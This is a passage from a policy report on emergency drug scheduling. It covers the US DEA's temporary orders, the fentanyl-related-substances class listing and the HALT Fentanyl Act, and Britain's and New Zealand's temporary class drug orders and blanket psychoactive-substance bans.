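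Kelly received 70 months in prison. *Ninth Demures on Isomer* (2017), a commentary on a legal blog, criticised the result because the DEA had made no findings about whether ethylone was dangerous or likely to be abused. The trial court had also refused to hear an expert who would have testified that an isomer does not necessarily have the same effects as the original drug. The 1985 fentanyl order gives that point some support, since it included two inactive compounds.

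The court's reading of the Act also has a weakness. The Act's broad definition of an isomer applies to hallucinogens, and the DEA did not place butylone among the hallucinogens until the permanent rule of March 2017, two years after Kelly's arrest. Tallman answered that the definition refers to schedule I generally and is not limited to permanent listings. He also noted that the DEA had since 1984 temporarily listed dozens of drugs with their isomers.

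Kelly was selling the powder as Ecstasy, so he was a poor example of an innocent person caught by surprise. A laboratory that unknowingly held an unnamed isomer would have a better claim. The Act punishes only knowing or intentional conduct, which protects someone who does not know what a substance is. Someone who does know can still be convicted without having heard of the order, because ignorance of the law is no defence.

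Even so, a temporary order gives clearer warning than the Analogue Act of 1986, which leaves people to judge whether an unlisted drug is too similar to a listed one. Courts have upheld convictions under that law too. The Ninth Circuit (2023) rejected two defendants' claim that the Act was too vague as applied to them, and found enough evidence that both had the knowledge the Act requires.

### Whether *Touby* would come out the same way now

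The nondelegation doctrine looked less settled after *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the Attorney General decide how its sex-offender registration law applied to people convicted before the law passed. Herman Gundy, who was convicted of failing to register, challenged that delegation. He lost, but only four justices endorsed the usual lenient test. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote and wrote that he would support reconsidering the test if a majority wished to. Three justices dissented, including Chief Justice Roberts.

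That majority did not appear in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. The Commission sets how much carriers must pay into it. The challengers called the payments a tax and argued that Congress must set a numerical limit on any tax an agency collects. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three, with Roberts in the majority.

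The judgment's reasoning is relevant to the question that *Touby* left open, although the case did not concern criminal law. Justice Kagan described the intelligible-principle test as the universal method for judging delegations and refused to create a stricter version for taxes, so a stricter version for crimes now seems less likely. The lower courts have moved the same way. On the day of the Supreme Court's decision, the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Keller* (2025) upheld the conviction of a California pain doctor who had prescribed opioids outside professional practice. He argued that regulations with criminal penalties need more than an intelligible principle, but the court said its own recent precedent had already rejected that view.

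The Supreme Court has not ruled on the point. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a delegation in future. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* treats the 2025 case as one in which the Court declined a chance to revive the nondelegation doctrine.

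The Toubys would very probably lose again. They conceded that the Act met the ordinary test, and the Court said that it would pass a stricter one. Even Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the dissents in 2019 and 2025, accepted in *Gundy* that Congress may make a rule depend on an official's finding of fact. Temporary scheduling comes close to that, because the DEA finds a hazard and penalties that Congress has already set then apply. The longer term weakens the Court's point that review is only postponed, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the *Kelly* order under the two-year version of the law without treating the length of the term as a problem.

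*Kelly* also relied on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. Under *Chevron*, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The overruling alone should not change the result in *Kelly*, because the Ninth Circuit found the Act clear and did not need to defer. A court that found the Act ambiguous would now have to choose the best reading itself, and Kelly's reading would have a better chance than under *Chevron*.

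A challenge to a particular order is more promising than a challenge to the power as a whole. The Act requires the DEA to consider "actual abuse", and the Court in *Touby* counted that requirement among the limits on the Attorney General's discretion. The August 2026 order covered MGM-16, an opioid not yet on the consumer market. A defendant could argue that the DEA relied on a prediction of abuse, although the Act requires it to consider abuse that has already happened. The DEA could reply that it must consider actual abuse but need not prove it for every order.

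Orders on synthetic cannabinoids or fentanyl variants raise the same questions when they name their compounds. A class-wide order is harder to defend under *Kelly* because a class of fentanyl variants can include thousands of substances with different formulas, most of which nobody has made or tested. Butylone, by contrast, has a limited number of isomers, and the Act defines "isomer".

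## Fentanyl-related substances: a temporary class order made permanent

On 6 February 2018 the DEA put a whole class of fentanyl variants in schedule I for two years. Congress extended the order ten times and then made the listing permanent by statute in July 2025. Scheduling by statute requires no scientific review.

### Why one-by-one orders failed

Fentanyl is an approved painkiller in schedule II, about 100 times as potent as morphine. Chemists can alter the molecule in many places and still get a drug with similar effects. From 2015 the DEA issued eight temporary orders on 17 such variants. According to the DEA's 2018 order, manufacturers abroad responded to each listing by changing another part of the molecule, and traffickers sold the new version in the United States as a "noncontrolled" drug. Selling it was still illegal under the Analogue Act, but prosecutors had to prove in every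 case that the variant was similar enough to a listed drug.

The DEA also took longer to control new variants than chemists took to produce them. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that one temporary order typically took over a year. According to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), the DEA identified 26 new variants between the start of 2016 and January 2018, about one a month.

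Overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone doubled over roughly the same period, from 9,945 in the year to January 2016 to 20,145 in the year to January 2017. Those figures include deaths from fentanyl itself, and there is no national count for the variants alone.

The DEA gave public notice of the class order on 29 December 2017 and issued it 39 days later, faster than any of the six orders of 2025 and 2026. The health department knew of no approved medicine or permitted trial in the class and did not object. The DEA justified its finding of an imminent hazard by arguing that known variants with the same structural changes had effects like fentanyl's. It therefore expected variants not yet on the market to be dangerous too.

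### What the class covers

A fentanyl molecule has a six-sided ring called piperidine in the middle. On one side, a two-carbon chain links it to a benzene ring. The chain and that benzene ring together form the phenethyl group. On the other side, a nitrogen atom holds a second benzene ring and a short piece called the propionyl group. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by at least one of five kinds of change.

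| Part of the fentanyl molecule | Change that brings a substance into the class |
|---|---|
| Benzene ring at the end of the two-carbon chain | Any other single ring takes its place |
| The chain or its benzene ring | Small groups attach to it, such as a fluorine atom or a short carbon group |
| Central piperidine ring | Small groups attach to it, from a slightly longer list |
| Second benzene ring | Another single aromatic ring takes its place, or the ring gains attachments |
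| Propionyl group | Another acyl group, the chemical family to which propionyl belongs, takes its place |

Combinations of these changes also count. The definition excludes any substance already on a schedule, and the 2018 order also exempted approved medicines and drugs in permitted trials. The DEA said it would publish the name of each new substance it identified in the class, but the controls applied whether or not it had published the name.

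Phenyl fentanyl fits the definition. It differs from fentanyl only by the last change in the table, the replacement of the propionyl group with a group ending in a benzene ring. The order therefore covered it without any test of its effects. In April 2021 the DEA permanently listed it and nine other members of the class by name, which removed it from the class but kept it in schedule I (Federal Register, 2021).

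Benzylfentanyl is outside the class because its chain has one carbon atom where fentanyl's has two, and none of the five changes in the definition shortens the chain. The DEA excluded it on purpose, because it was one of the two inactive compounds in the 1985 order. Since May 2020 the DEA has controlled it separately as a chemical used to make fentanyl.

The definition depends only on chemical structure, which gives chemists and courts a clear answer but can make a harmless substance illegal. Health department officials told GAO that adding a test of pharmacological activity would reduce the number of harmless substances in schedule I. Congress had required both a listed structure and activity at the cannabinoid receptor for synthetic cannabinoids in 2012. The DEA objected that, with such a test, nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until a laboratory had tested it.

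### Ten extensions

The order was due to lapse on 6 February 2020. The DEA could not extend it for a third year itself, because it had not begun ordinary listing proceedings for the class. Congress extended the order instead, and the President signed the extension on the day the order would have expired. The DEA later explained that this left no gap in control.

| When the extension came | New expiry date |
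|---|---|
| 6 February 2020 | 6 May 2021 |
| 4 May 2021 | 22 October 2021 |
| By October 2021 | End of January 2022 |
| December 2021 | 18 February 2022 |
| Three more times in 2022 | 31 December 2022, after the last of the three |
| 29 December 2022 | 31 December 2024 |
| By the end of 2024 | A date in 2025 |
| 15 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |

The May 2021 extension came two days before the deadline (White House, 2021). After that, Congress often postponed the deadline in spending bills. When a House subcommittee met in December 2021 to discuss a permanent listing, a stopgap funding bill introduced that morning already contained the next extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). The two-year extension of December 2022 was part of a large appropriations act (Federal Register, 2024). The last extension, in U.S. Congress' *Temporary Reauthorization and Study of the Emergency Scheduling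 of Fentanyl Analogues Act* as amended in March 2025, also came through a funding law.

Filter's *Why Would the Temporary Class-Wide Fentanyl Bans Ever Expire?* lists seven extensions of the temporary order in 2021 and 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) reports ten in total.

### What the HALT Fentanyl Act changed

The President signed the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025; Public Law 119-26) on 16 July 2025, eleven weeks before the temporary order would have lapsed. By then the temporary listing had lasted almost seven and a half years. The HALT Fentanyl Act repeats the five structural changes from 2018 and adds no test of pharmacological activity. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit, but a substance missing from the list is still in schedule I if its structure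 matches.

The Act also settled a disagreement among commentators about how mandatory minimum sentences applied to the class. Existing law set minimums for trafficking in "any analogue" of fentanyl, and the Act added fentanyl-related substances by name. Trafficking 10 grams of a mixture that contains a detectable amount of one carries at least five years in prison, and 100 grams carries at least ten. For fentanyl itself, the ten-year minimum starts at 400 grams. Because the whole mixture counts toward the weight, a trace of a covered variant in 10 grams of heroin is enough for the five-year minimum.

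Congress made research easier for all schedule I drugs, not only fentanyl-related substances. Scientists with federal funding or an FDA-permitted trial can now use a shorter procedure. Those who already hold a research registration for schedule I or II may start 30 days after notifying the DEA. For those without one, the DEA has 45 days to register them or begin proceedings to refuse registration. One registration can cover several of an institution's sites in the same city or county, and colleagues can work under it. Scientists who are already studying a substance when it enters schedule I may continue without a break if they hold a schedule I registration and apply to add the substance within 90 days.

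Many of these changes came from a federal working group, led by the White House drug policy office, that reported to Congress in 2019. The group supported a permanent class listing but wanted a quick way to remove substances that proved harmless. The health department would have had to assess four factors instead of the usual eight. The DEA would then have had 90 days to act on a substance with no potential for abuse, and 180 days for one with low potential. The Biden administration proposed a similar fast procedure in 2021.

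The HALT Fentanyl Act did not create a fast route for removing substances from the class. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the DEA can remove one only through its usual procedure, unless Congress passes another law. A rival bill, the SAFE Act, would have created a fast route and exempted the class from the mandatory minimums. It would also have let courts resentence people convicted over a substance that the authorities later moved to a lighter schedule or removed from control.

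### What happened after 2018

The first extension law required GAO to study the order's effects. GAO compared forensic laboratory reports of seized drugs from the two years before the order and the two years after. It also reviewed prosecutions and research applications, and interviewed federal officials and 21 outside organisations.

| Measure | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
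| Laboratory reports of variants not listed by name | 7,058 in 2016–2017 | 787 in 2018–2019 |
| New variants the DEA identified | 26 in 25 months | 12 in 30 months, to July 2020 |
| Laboratory reports of all fentanyl variants and related compounds | 28,464 in 2016–2017 | 43,967 in 2018–2019 |

Much of the 89 per cent fall in reports, from 7,058 to 787, reflects a change in what GAO counted. Shortly before the class order, the DEA had listed 11 variants by name, and GAO left these out of its count for 2018 and 2019. Adding back their 5,065 reports from those two years gives a total of 5,852, a fall of about 17 per cent. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the trade in existing variants shrank by much less than 89 per cent.

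The slowdown in new variants is better evidence of deterrence, because the order was meant to discourage people from designing them. The rate fell from about one a month to one every two and a half months. The new variants were also rare. Laboratories reported one older variant, acryl fentanyl, 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total for all 12 variants that appeared after the order. By November 2024 the DEA knew of 38 new substances that fit the definition, most of them from isolated reports, and it took this as proof that the class approach worked (DEA, 2024).

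Reports would also be isolated if traffickers had lost interest in variants for some other reason. GAO did not try to separate the causes. It had only two years of data after the order, and China, then a major source of the variants, introduced its own class-wide control in May 2019. DEA officials thought the class order, the listings by name and China's law had all contributed, and that the class order had contributed most to the fall in new variants. Prices, laboratory methods and police priorities may also have affected the figures.

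Overdose deaths are no better a test of the order. Human Rights Watch (2021) noted that deaths involving fentanyl and its variants rose steeply while the order was in force, and that more than 93,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2020. But those deaths include deaths from fentanyl itself, which the order did not cover, and from other drugs, so they may have risen even if the order kept new variants off the market.

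### Prosecutions and laboratory tests

Federal prosecutors had used the class listing in only eight cases by December 2020. Four involved people acting alone, and the other four involved street-level dealers in larger trafficking groups. GAO found at least 388 federal cases involving fentanyl variants of any kind in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and officials said most involved variants already listed by name.

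Later figures don't show how often prosecutors relied on the class. The number of people sentenced for trafficking in fentanyl variants rose from 126 in fiscal 2019 to 348 in 2024, but the Sentencing Commission does not generally separate members of the class from variants listed by name. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider requiring agencies to record the difference. By then, Congress had extended the order ten times without that data.

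The health department had evaluated 15 members of the class by March 2021. All 15 activated opioid receptors and had a high potential for abuse, as the DEA had predicted from their structure. But they had already appeared in seized drugs, and traffickers have little reason to sell something that does not work. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the thousands of substances that nobody has made.

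Even if a random sample of 15 substances were all active, that would not firmly rule out a class in which almost one substance in five was inactive. If 18 per cent of the class were inactive, the chance of drawing 15 active substances in a row would be 0.82 to the power of 15, or about 5 per cent.

### Did suppliers move to nitazenes?

Nitazenes appeared on the illicit market a year after the American order and in the same year as China's. Their core structure differs from fentanyl's, so a rule about changes to the fentanyl molecule cannot cover them. Once every simple variant of fentanyl was illegal, a supplier looking for an unlisted opioid would have had good reason to try nitazenes.

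The timing is consistent with class-wide controls pushing suppliers toward nitazenes, but it cannot show which law mattered, or whether either did. China's control came closer to the appearance of nitazenes and applied where many of the drugs were made. Britain has controlled fentanyl variants by their structure since 1986, and the DEA based its own definition on the British one. Suppliers to Britain therefore had the same reason to switch from fentanyl variants more than thirty years before nitazenes appeared. A class-wide order may be one reason suppliers chose nitazenes, but the British case suggests that it was not enough on its own.

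There is better evidence of a move to ordinary fentanyl. GAO cites data from 28 states and the District of Columbia showing that deaths involving fentanyl rose in the second half of 2018, while deaths involving its variants fell. Federal sentences for fentanyl trafficking then rose from 895 in fiscal 2019 to 3,639 in 2024, about ten times the number for variants. Selling fentanyl without authorisation was already illegal, so the buyers and sellers who switched to it were not looking for a legal loophole.

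Trafficking routes also changed. At American ports, seizures of fentanyl and its variants from China fell from 352 in fiscal 2018 to 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020, while seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. Most of the decline in seizures from China came before China's law took effect. Suppliers may have been anticipating the law or reacting to better mail screening. Officials also saw trafficking groups importing more raw chemicals to make fentanyl in Mexico.

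To test whether the American order pushed suppliers to nitazenes, researchers would need to compare similar markets with and without class-wide control, or find suppliers' own records of why they changed products. American seizure counts from before and after 2018 provide neither kind of evidence. Either way, the order's definition is limited because it depends on chemical structure and so leaves out nitazenes. A 2019 bill would have listed every drug that activates the main opioid receptor, whatever its structure, which would have included all seven nitazenes that the DEA listed in October 2025.

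### The case for permanence and the case against

Law enforcement officials mainly defended the class listing as a deterrent. A chemist gains nothing from altering fentanyl if the new version is illegal before anyone sells it. DEA officials expected production of variants to resume if the order lapsed. That is plausible and consistent with the slowdown in new variants, but cheap fentanyl from Mexico may have removed most of the incentive to make them even without the order.

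They also argued that a class listing makes trials simpler and more consistent. Under the Analogue Act, each side may call experts on a drug's chemistry and effects, and different juries can reach different conclusions about the same drug. GAO heard of three cases involving one substance, which was not a fentanyl variant. It counted as an analogue in two of them but not in the third. Defence lawyers can reply that prosecutors seldom need the class listing, because about three-quarters of federal cases involving fentanyl variants in fiscal 2019 and 2020 also included another schedule I drug, such as heroin. Justice Department officials answered that charging only the other drug may lead to a lighter sentence.

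The main objection is that people could go to prison over a substance with no effect. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a member of the class acts like fentanyl, and defendants cannot escape conviction by showing that it does not. Justice Department officials told GAO that such a prosecution was unlikely and that they would consult chemists if one arose, though they had no specific guidance. Their assurance is less convincing because civil rights groups knew of at least three people charged since 2018 with schedule I offences involving benzylfentanyl, which is inactive and outside the class.

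More than 100 civil rights groups also opposed the listing because of the mandatory minimums. In a letter to Congress, they warned of more pretrial detention, more imprisonment and wider racial disparities (Human Rights Watch, *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances*, 2021). A trace of a covered variant can decide a dealer's sentence even if the dealer did not know it was in the batch. Prosecutors must still prove that the dealer knew the batch contained some controlled drug. Judges can go below the minimum for defendants who help the police or qualify for an exception known as the safety valve. The small number of early cases suggests that the effect was limited, at least until 2020.

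The objection about research partly concerns undiscovered medicines. The DEA had listed by name 31 variants that would otherwise have fitted the definition, and five of them (16 per cent) had a medical use. One of the five is remifentanil, which surgical patients receive for pain. If it had been discovered after 2018, it would have entered schedule I with the rest of the class.

The DEA replied that it had approved all 28 scientists who applied to study the class by January 2020, taking a median of 56 days after an application was complete. But that count leaves out scientists who never applied. Officials at the National Institutes of Health said that getting every approval, including those from states and universities, could take more than a year. The 2025 Act partly addresses the objection by shortening the federal process for many of these projects, but it does little about state and university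 approvals.

Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice reform group, called the temporary order an understandable response but said it had limitations as a permanent measure. It thought that simply extending the order risked unjust prosecutions, and that letting it lapse would give up any deterrent effect. Listing the class permanently but quickly removing harmless substances would have partly addressed both concerns. The DEA could have kept its clear structural rule, and scientists would have had a workable way to correct its mistakes.

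### Why the deadline led to extensions

A two-year limit is useful only if reviewers can finish their work in that time. The health department can evaluate one drug at a time. The DEA asked it to assess 16 members of the class in 2019, and it had finished 15 by March 2021, about two years after the first request. At that pace, reviewing a thousand substances would take more than a century.

The DEA did not ask for a review of the whole class until February 2020, the month the order was due to lapse. In January, a senior health official had told Congress that such a review might not be feasible. The Congressional Research Service noted that a permanent listing by the DEA without findings on each substance could have been vulnerable in court. The agencies therefore asked Congress to list the class by statute.

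That turned a deadline for a scientific review into a deadline for legislation. Members of Congress disagreed about sentencing and removal, and an extension let them put off those disputes. Letting the order lapse during an overdose crisis would have looked like legalising fentanyl variants, even though the Analogue Act would still have applied. The people a lapse might have helped, such as future defendants and scientists who had not yet started a project, were also hard to organise. Filter correctly predicted in 2024 that Congress would not let the order expire.

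Temporary drug listings sometimes end. Besides the two compounds dropped in 1986, the DEA temporarily listed the drug TFMPP in September 2002 and released it in March 2004, after the health department declined to recommend control. These were all named substances that scientists could test before the deadline. Testing could not have ended the 2018 class listing in the same way, because finding one member harmless would not have settled the status of the rest.

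The DEA has continued to review individual members of the class. On 18 September 2025, two months after the Act, it permanently listed seven of them by name, according to Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling*. Removing a substance is much harder. As of GAO's 2021 report, the DEA had never removed a drug from schedule I for low abuse potential after permanently listing it through the ordinary procedure. For a member of the fentanyl class, the eight-factor analysis needed for removal may be its first scientific evaluation.

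## Temporary class drug orders in the United Kingdom and New Zealand

In 2011, Britain and New Zealand both gave ministers emergency powers to list drugs. Making, importing or selling a listed drug became a crime, but possessing it for personal use did not. Under American temporary scheduling, by contrast, users can face prison from the first day. Britain and New Zealand later banned the sale of nearly all unlisted psychoactive drugs as well, which reduced the need for emergency listing.

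### The British procedure

The *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011* added section 2A to the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* from 15 November 2011. The section lets the British home secretary make a temporary class drug order on any substance that is not already in Class A, B or C. These are the permanent classes, and Class A carries the heaviest penalties. To qualify for an order, a drug must be one that people are misusing or are likely to misuse, and the misuse must be having harmful effects or be capable of having them.

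This is a lower standard than the American "imminent hazard". Likely misuse is enough, so a British minister could list a drug like MGM-16, the opioid the DEA restricted before it reached consumers, without having to argue about whether anyone had abused it.

The minister must first involve the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), the government's independent panel of drug experts. The council can recommend an order if it finds that the drug meets the test. Otherwise the minister must consult the council before deciding. The Act doesn't require the council to agree, so a minister could legally make an order against its advice. If the threat is urgent and significant, the minister need only consult the council's chair or a member the chair has delegated to.

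The Act sets no deadline for the advice. In practice the council has up to 20 working days to answer a referral, according to *UK law response to new psychoactive substances (NPS/new synthetic drugs)*, a Home Office account from the NSW Parliament. At this stage the council considers harm to health and how widely people use the drug, and leaves social harms for the full review.

Parliament votes after the order is in force. The order lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it, but anything done under it before then remains valid. Both Houses must approve a permanent listing before it takes effect.

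The 40-day count excludes any period when Parliament is dissolved or both Houses are adjourned for more than four days, which can delay the vote considerably. *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2015* took effect on 10 April, during a general election campaign, but the government did not lay it before Parliament until 19 May. People were subject to new criminal penalties for more than five weeks before any member could formally consider them.

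An approved order lasts one year, or until a permanent listing replaces it. The Act has no procedure for extending an order, but it does not stop the minister from making a new one on the same drug.

### Why possession is not an offence

Making, supplying, importing or exporting a temporary class drug, or possessing it with intent to supply, carries a maximum penalty of 14 years in prison, the same as for a Class B drug. Under the 2011 Act, possessing the drug for personal use is not an offence. Police can still search people they suspect of carrying it and can seize and destroy what they find. Intentionally obstructing such a search is a crime.

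The government wanted to reduce supply while the council studied the drug, and it didn't need to prosecute users to do so. Sparing them also limits the damage from a mistaken listing. If the drug turns out to be harmless, sellers will have lost their trade and some may have gone to prison, but nobody will have a criminal record for using it. People who share the drug with friends are less protected, because sharing can count as supply.

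### Methoxetamine, the first order

Online sellers advertised methoxetamine, also called "mexxy", as a safe alternative to ketamine. Users reported similar but sometimes longer-lasting effects, and its harms included severe dissociation, paranoid thoughts and cardiovascular symptoms, according to ACMD (2012). The government identified the drug through its early warning system in 2011, months before it asked for advice.

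| Date | Step | Days after referral |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2012 | The government refers methoxetamine to the council | 0 |
| 23 March 2012 | The council gives its initial advice | 18 |
| 29 March 2012 | The Home Office makes the order | 24 |
| 5 April 2012 | The order takes effect | 31 |
| 22 May 2012 | The House of Lords debates the order in committee | 78 |
| 18 October 2012 | The council delivers its full report | 227 |
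| 26 February 2013 | Permanent control in Class B begins | 358 |

The restriction on methoxetamine came a month after the referral, whereas the DEA's order on seven nitazenes took six months. British officials had asked police forces, toxicology laboratories and health bodies for information on the drug, and the first replies came within an hour. The council used 15 of the 20 working days it was allowed.

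The full review then took about six and a half months from the start of the order, which left time for Parliament to approve a permanent listing about five weeks before the order would have expired. A one-year limit works reasonably well for a single named drug if the reviewers start at once.

More than 70 websites had stopped offering methoxetamine by the time the order took effect, and police made 49 seizures in the next six months. The Serious Organised Crime Agency's unconfirmed figure for the amount seized was over 8 kilograms. These numbers suggest that many sellers complied, but they don't measure how many people still used the drug. A website that dropped methoxetamine could also offer an unlisted drug instead.

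Permanent control was harsher on users than the temporary order. Barnes (2012) reported in Police Professional that they would face up to five years in prison. Permanent control also covered more substances, because it used a structural definition that included many related compounds, while the temporary order had named only methoxetamine and its simple derivatives, such as salts and esters. Ketamine, the drug that methoxetamine imitates, stayed in Class C until 2014, so methoxetamine was in a stricter class than ketamine for more than a year.

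The same round of permanent listings included O-desmethyltramadol, the opioid that the DEA did not restrict until August 2026.

### The later orders

Ministers made several more orders up to June 2016, the month after a blanket ban on selling psychoactive substances took effect, and then none for about ten years.

| In force from | Drugs | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2013 | NBOMe hallucinogens and benzofuran stimulants | Permanent control in June 2014, with the NBOMe group in Class A and the benzofurans in Class B |
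| 10 April 2015 | Ethylphenidate and four other relatives of methylphenidate (Ritalin) | Class B in 2017 |
| 27 June 2015 | Two more relatives of methylphenidate | Class B in 2017 |
| 27 November 2015 | Methiopropamine, a stimulant | Class B in 2017 |
| 27 June 2016 | The methylphenidate group again | Class B in 2017 |
| 11 June 2026 | Seven orphines, a group of synthetic opioids | Temporary, until June 2027 at the latest |

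After an order restricted ethylphenidate in April 2015, some people who had injected it switched to methiopropamine, which was still legal to sell. The council sent its advice on methiopropamine on 18 November (Penning, 2015), and the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) (No. 3) Order 2015* was in force nine days later (TSO, 2016).

The Act's one-year limit is less strict than it looks, because ministers can make another order for the same drugs. The methylphenidate group still had no permanent listing in 2016, so they made *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2016*. Parliament had to vote again, which is a stronger check than an extension by the agency alone, but the drugs stayed in a temporary class for more than a year.

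All the drugs restricted between 2012 and 2016 later came under permanent control. As with the American orders, this may be because the initial advice was good, or only because few people had much to gain from lifting the restrictions on a drug.

### What the 2016 Act changed

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 removed most of the advantage of selling an unlisted drug. Since May 2016 it has been an offence to make, supply or import almost any substance meant to be taken for its effect on the mind. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines, and drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. Supply carries up to seven years in prison, half the maximum under a temporary order. Possession for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other custodial settings.

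A 2018 Home Office review of the Act found that open sale in shops had largely ended and that use had fallen among adults in general. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and use of synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among homeless people. Other causes may also have contributed to the fall in use, since the review compared periods before and after the Act but had no comparison with a similar country without a ban.

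Police can now act against sellers of a new drug without waiting for it to be listed, which is probably why ministers made no temporary orders for a decade. Listing still raises the maximum penalty and spares prosecutors from having to prove that the substance is psychoactive. Proving this costs money, and Jones (2026), in *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD (accessible)*, described a government programme that supplies reference samples and pays for expert witnesses in cases under the 2016 Act.

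### Orphines, 2026

The first new order in ten years covered orphines, which the Belgian chemist Paul Janssen had studied as possible painkillers in the 1960s. Suppliers have turned to them as more countries control fentanyl variants and nitazenes, according to ACMD (2026). Some orphines appear to be at least as potent as fentanyl, though much of the evidence comes from laboratory binding studies and old animal tests.

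In July 2022 the council reviewed brorphine, an earlier orphine, and advised ministers to consider a wider definition if variants appeared. Deaths in Britain began in spring 2025. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told MPs that orphines had been involved in at least 22 deaths by July 2026, 14 of them between December and March, according to *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

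On 30 April 2026 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) recommended putting seven named orphines in Class A, along with many others covered by two structural definitions. It advised a temporary order on the seven if permanent control could not be introduced quickly. Jones agreed on 18 May. She explained in the Home Office's *Government response to the ACMD's seventh addendum on orphines (accessible)* (2026) that permanent control could take months, because both Houses had to debate it before the Privy Council made the order. The temporary order took effect on 11 June, six weeks after the advice.

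Although the last step was quick, more than a year passed between the first deaths and the restriction, most of it before the council reported. An emergency procedure can shorten the legal process but cannot make up for late detection.

The order also shows that temporary control can be weaker than permanent control. *Fifteen new synthetic opioids to be made illegal*, a government announcement about other drugs, gives the Class A maximums as seven years for possession and life for supply. Under the temporary order, orphine dealers face up to 14 years and users face no penalty. In the American bromazolam case, by contrast, the emergency listing was much stricter than the UN's classification. The British rule protects people from heavy punishment based on early evidence, but it also sets lower maximum sentences for dealers in a drug that the council already considers as dangerous as other Class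 A opioids.

Only three of the seven orphines had been linked to British deaths. The EU's drugs agency had reported the other four on European markets, so the order relied partly on the likelihood of misuse. Supporters of researchers have opposed the United States' listing of one of the seven, the experimental opioid SR-17018. Britain's medicines regulator told the council that it had no record of clinical trials of the orphines in the report. Anyone who wants to study one now needs a Home Office licence.

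The government could have written a class-wide order, since section 2A lets it specify drugs by description. According to *Circular 002/2026* (2026), the Home Office's notice to police, it followed the council's advice to name only the seven because the evidence of immediate risk was strongest for those. A badly drawn class definition could also have restricted useful drugs. Janssen developed related molecules with little opioid activity, and two of them, benperidol and droperidol, became antipsychotic medicines.

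An opposition MP objected that an Australian monitoring network had identified 14 orphines, so suppliers might switch to one the order had missed. That is a fair criticism of listing drugs by name, but the consequence is less serious than in 2012 because selling an unnamed orphine is still a crime under the 2016 Act, though with a lower maximum sentence.

The 2016 Act excludes drugs that the 1971 Act controls, so the order took the seven orphines out of the 2016 Act. Possessing them in prison had been an offence under that Act, but it is not one under a temporary order. The council warned ministers about this. In 2019 it had concluded that the lack of a specific possession offence did not much affect drug use in custody, but it was no longer sure now that potent synthetic opioids were more available.

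The Commons approved the order on 13 July, four days before the 40-day limit, and the Lords considered it in committee the next day. Jones promised permanent control well within the year but gave no date. If that control comes late, the orphines will fall back under the 2016 Act unless she makes another order. In September 2026 she chose the ordinary procedure for synthetic cathinones, accepting the council's proposal to widen their Class B definition and promising draft legislation "as a matter of urgency".

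### New Zealand: from temporary bans to approval before sale

New Zealand's power dates from August 2011, when corner shops were openly selling smokable synthetic cannabinoids under names such as Kronic. An amendment to its Misuse of Drugs Act 1975 let a minister restrict a substance by publishing a notice in the official gazette. The minister had to be satisfied that it posed, or might pose, a risk of harm. A notice lasted a year, and the minister could extend it once for another year.

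New Zealand's minister did not have to consult the country's expert committee on drugs before restricting a substance. This made the procedure simpler than Britain's, where even an urgent order requires the opinion of at least one member of the advisory council, but it also meant that no scientist outside the ministry had to look at the evidence first. In both countries, sellers and importers faced prosecution, but possession for personal use was not an offence.

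The first notices took more than 40 products off the shelves. Each restriction worked against the substance it named, but manufacturers soon released new products containing unlisted cannabinoids, so sellers could keep the same customers. The government responded with more notices, and by 2013 these covered around thirty substances.

New Zealand then reversed the rule with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013, which took effect in July of that year and banned the sale of any psychoactive product that a regulator had not approved. To get approval, the manufacturer had to show that the product posed no more than a low risk of harm. A seller therefore gained nothing by inventing a new substance, because it was illegal until someone had paid to test it.

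The full approval system was not ready when the Act began, so the regulator gave interim approval to more than 40 products already on the market. The number of shops selling them fell from an estimated several thousand to fewer than 200. But interim approval let the products stay on sale before anyone had shown that they were safe. It relied largely on the absence of reported harm, which is weak evidence for drugs sold for only a short time.

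Complaints about dependence and about disorder around the remaining shops grew quickly. In May 2014, ten months after the Act took effect, Parliament cancelled all the interim approvals. It also barred companies from using animal tests to show that a product was safe, which made full approval much harder to obtain. No product gained full approval in the following decade, so a law designed to create a regulated market has worked as a general ban, much like Britain's Act of 2016.

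New Zealand's general ban is somewhat harsher on users than Britain's but more lenient on sellers. Possessing an unapproved product can bring a fine of up to 500 New Zealand dollars, whereas British law punishes possession only in prisons and other places of custody. Sellers face a maximum of two years in prison. After synthetic cannabinoids were linked to dozens of deaths, New Zealand's Parliament put two of them in Class A in 2019 and allowed temporary orders on other emerging drugs, so that police could use the stronger powers in the main drug law.

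## The EU early warning and risk assessment system for new drugs

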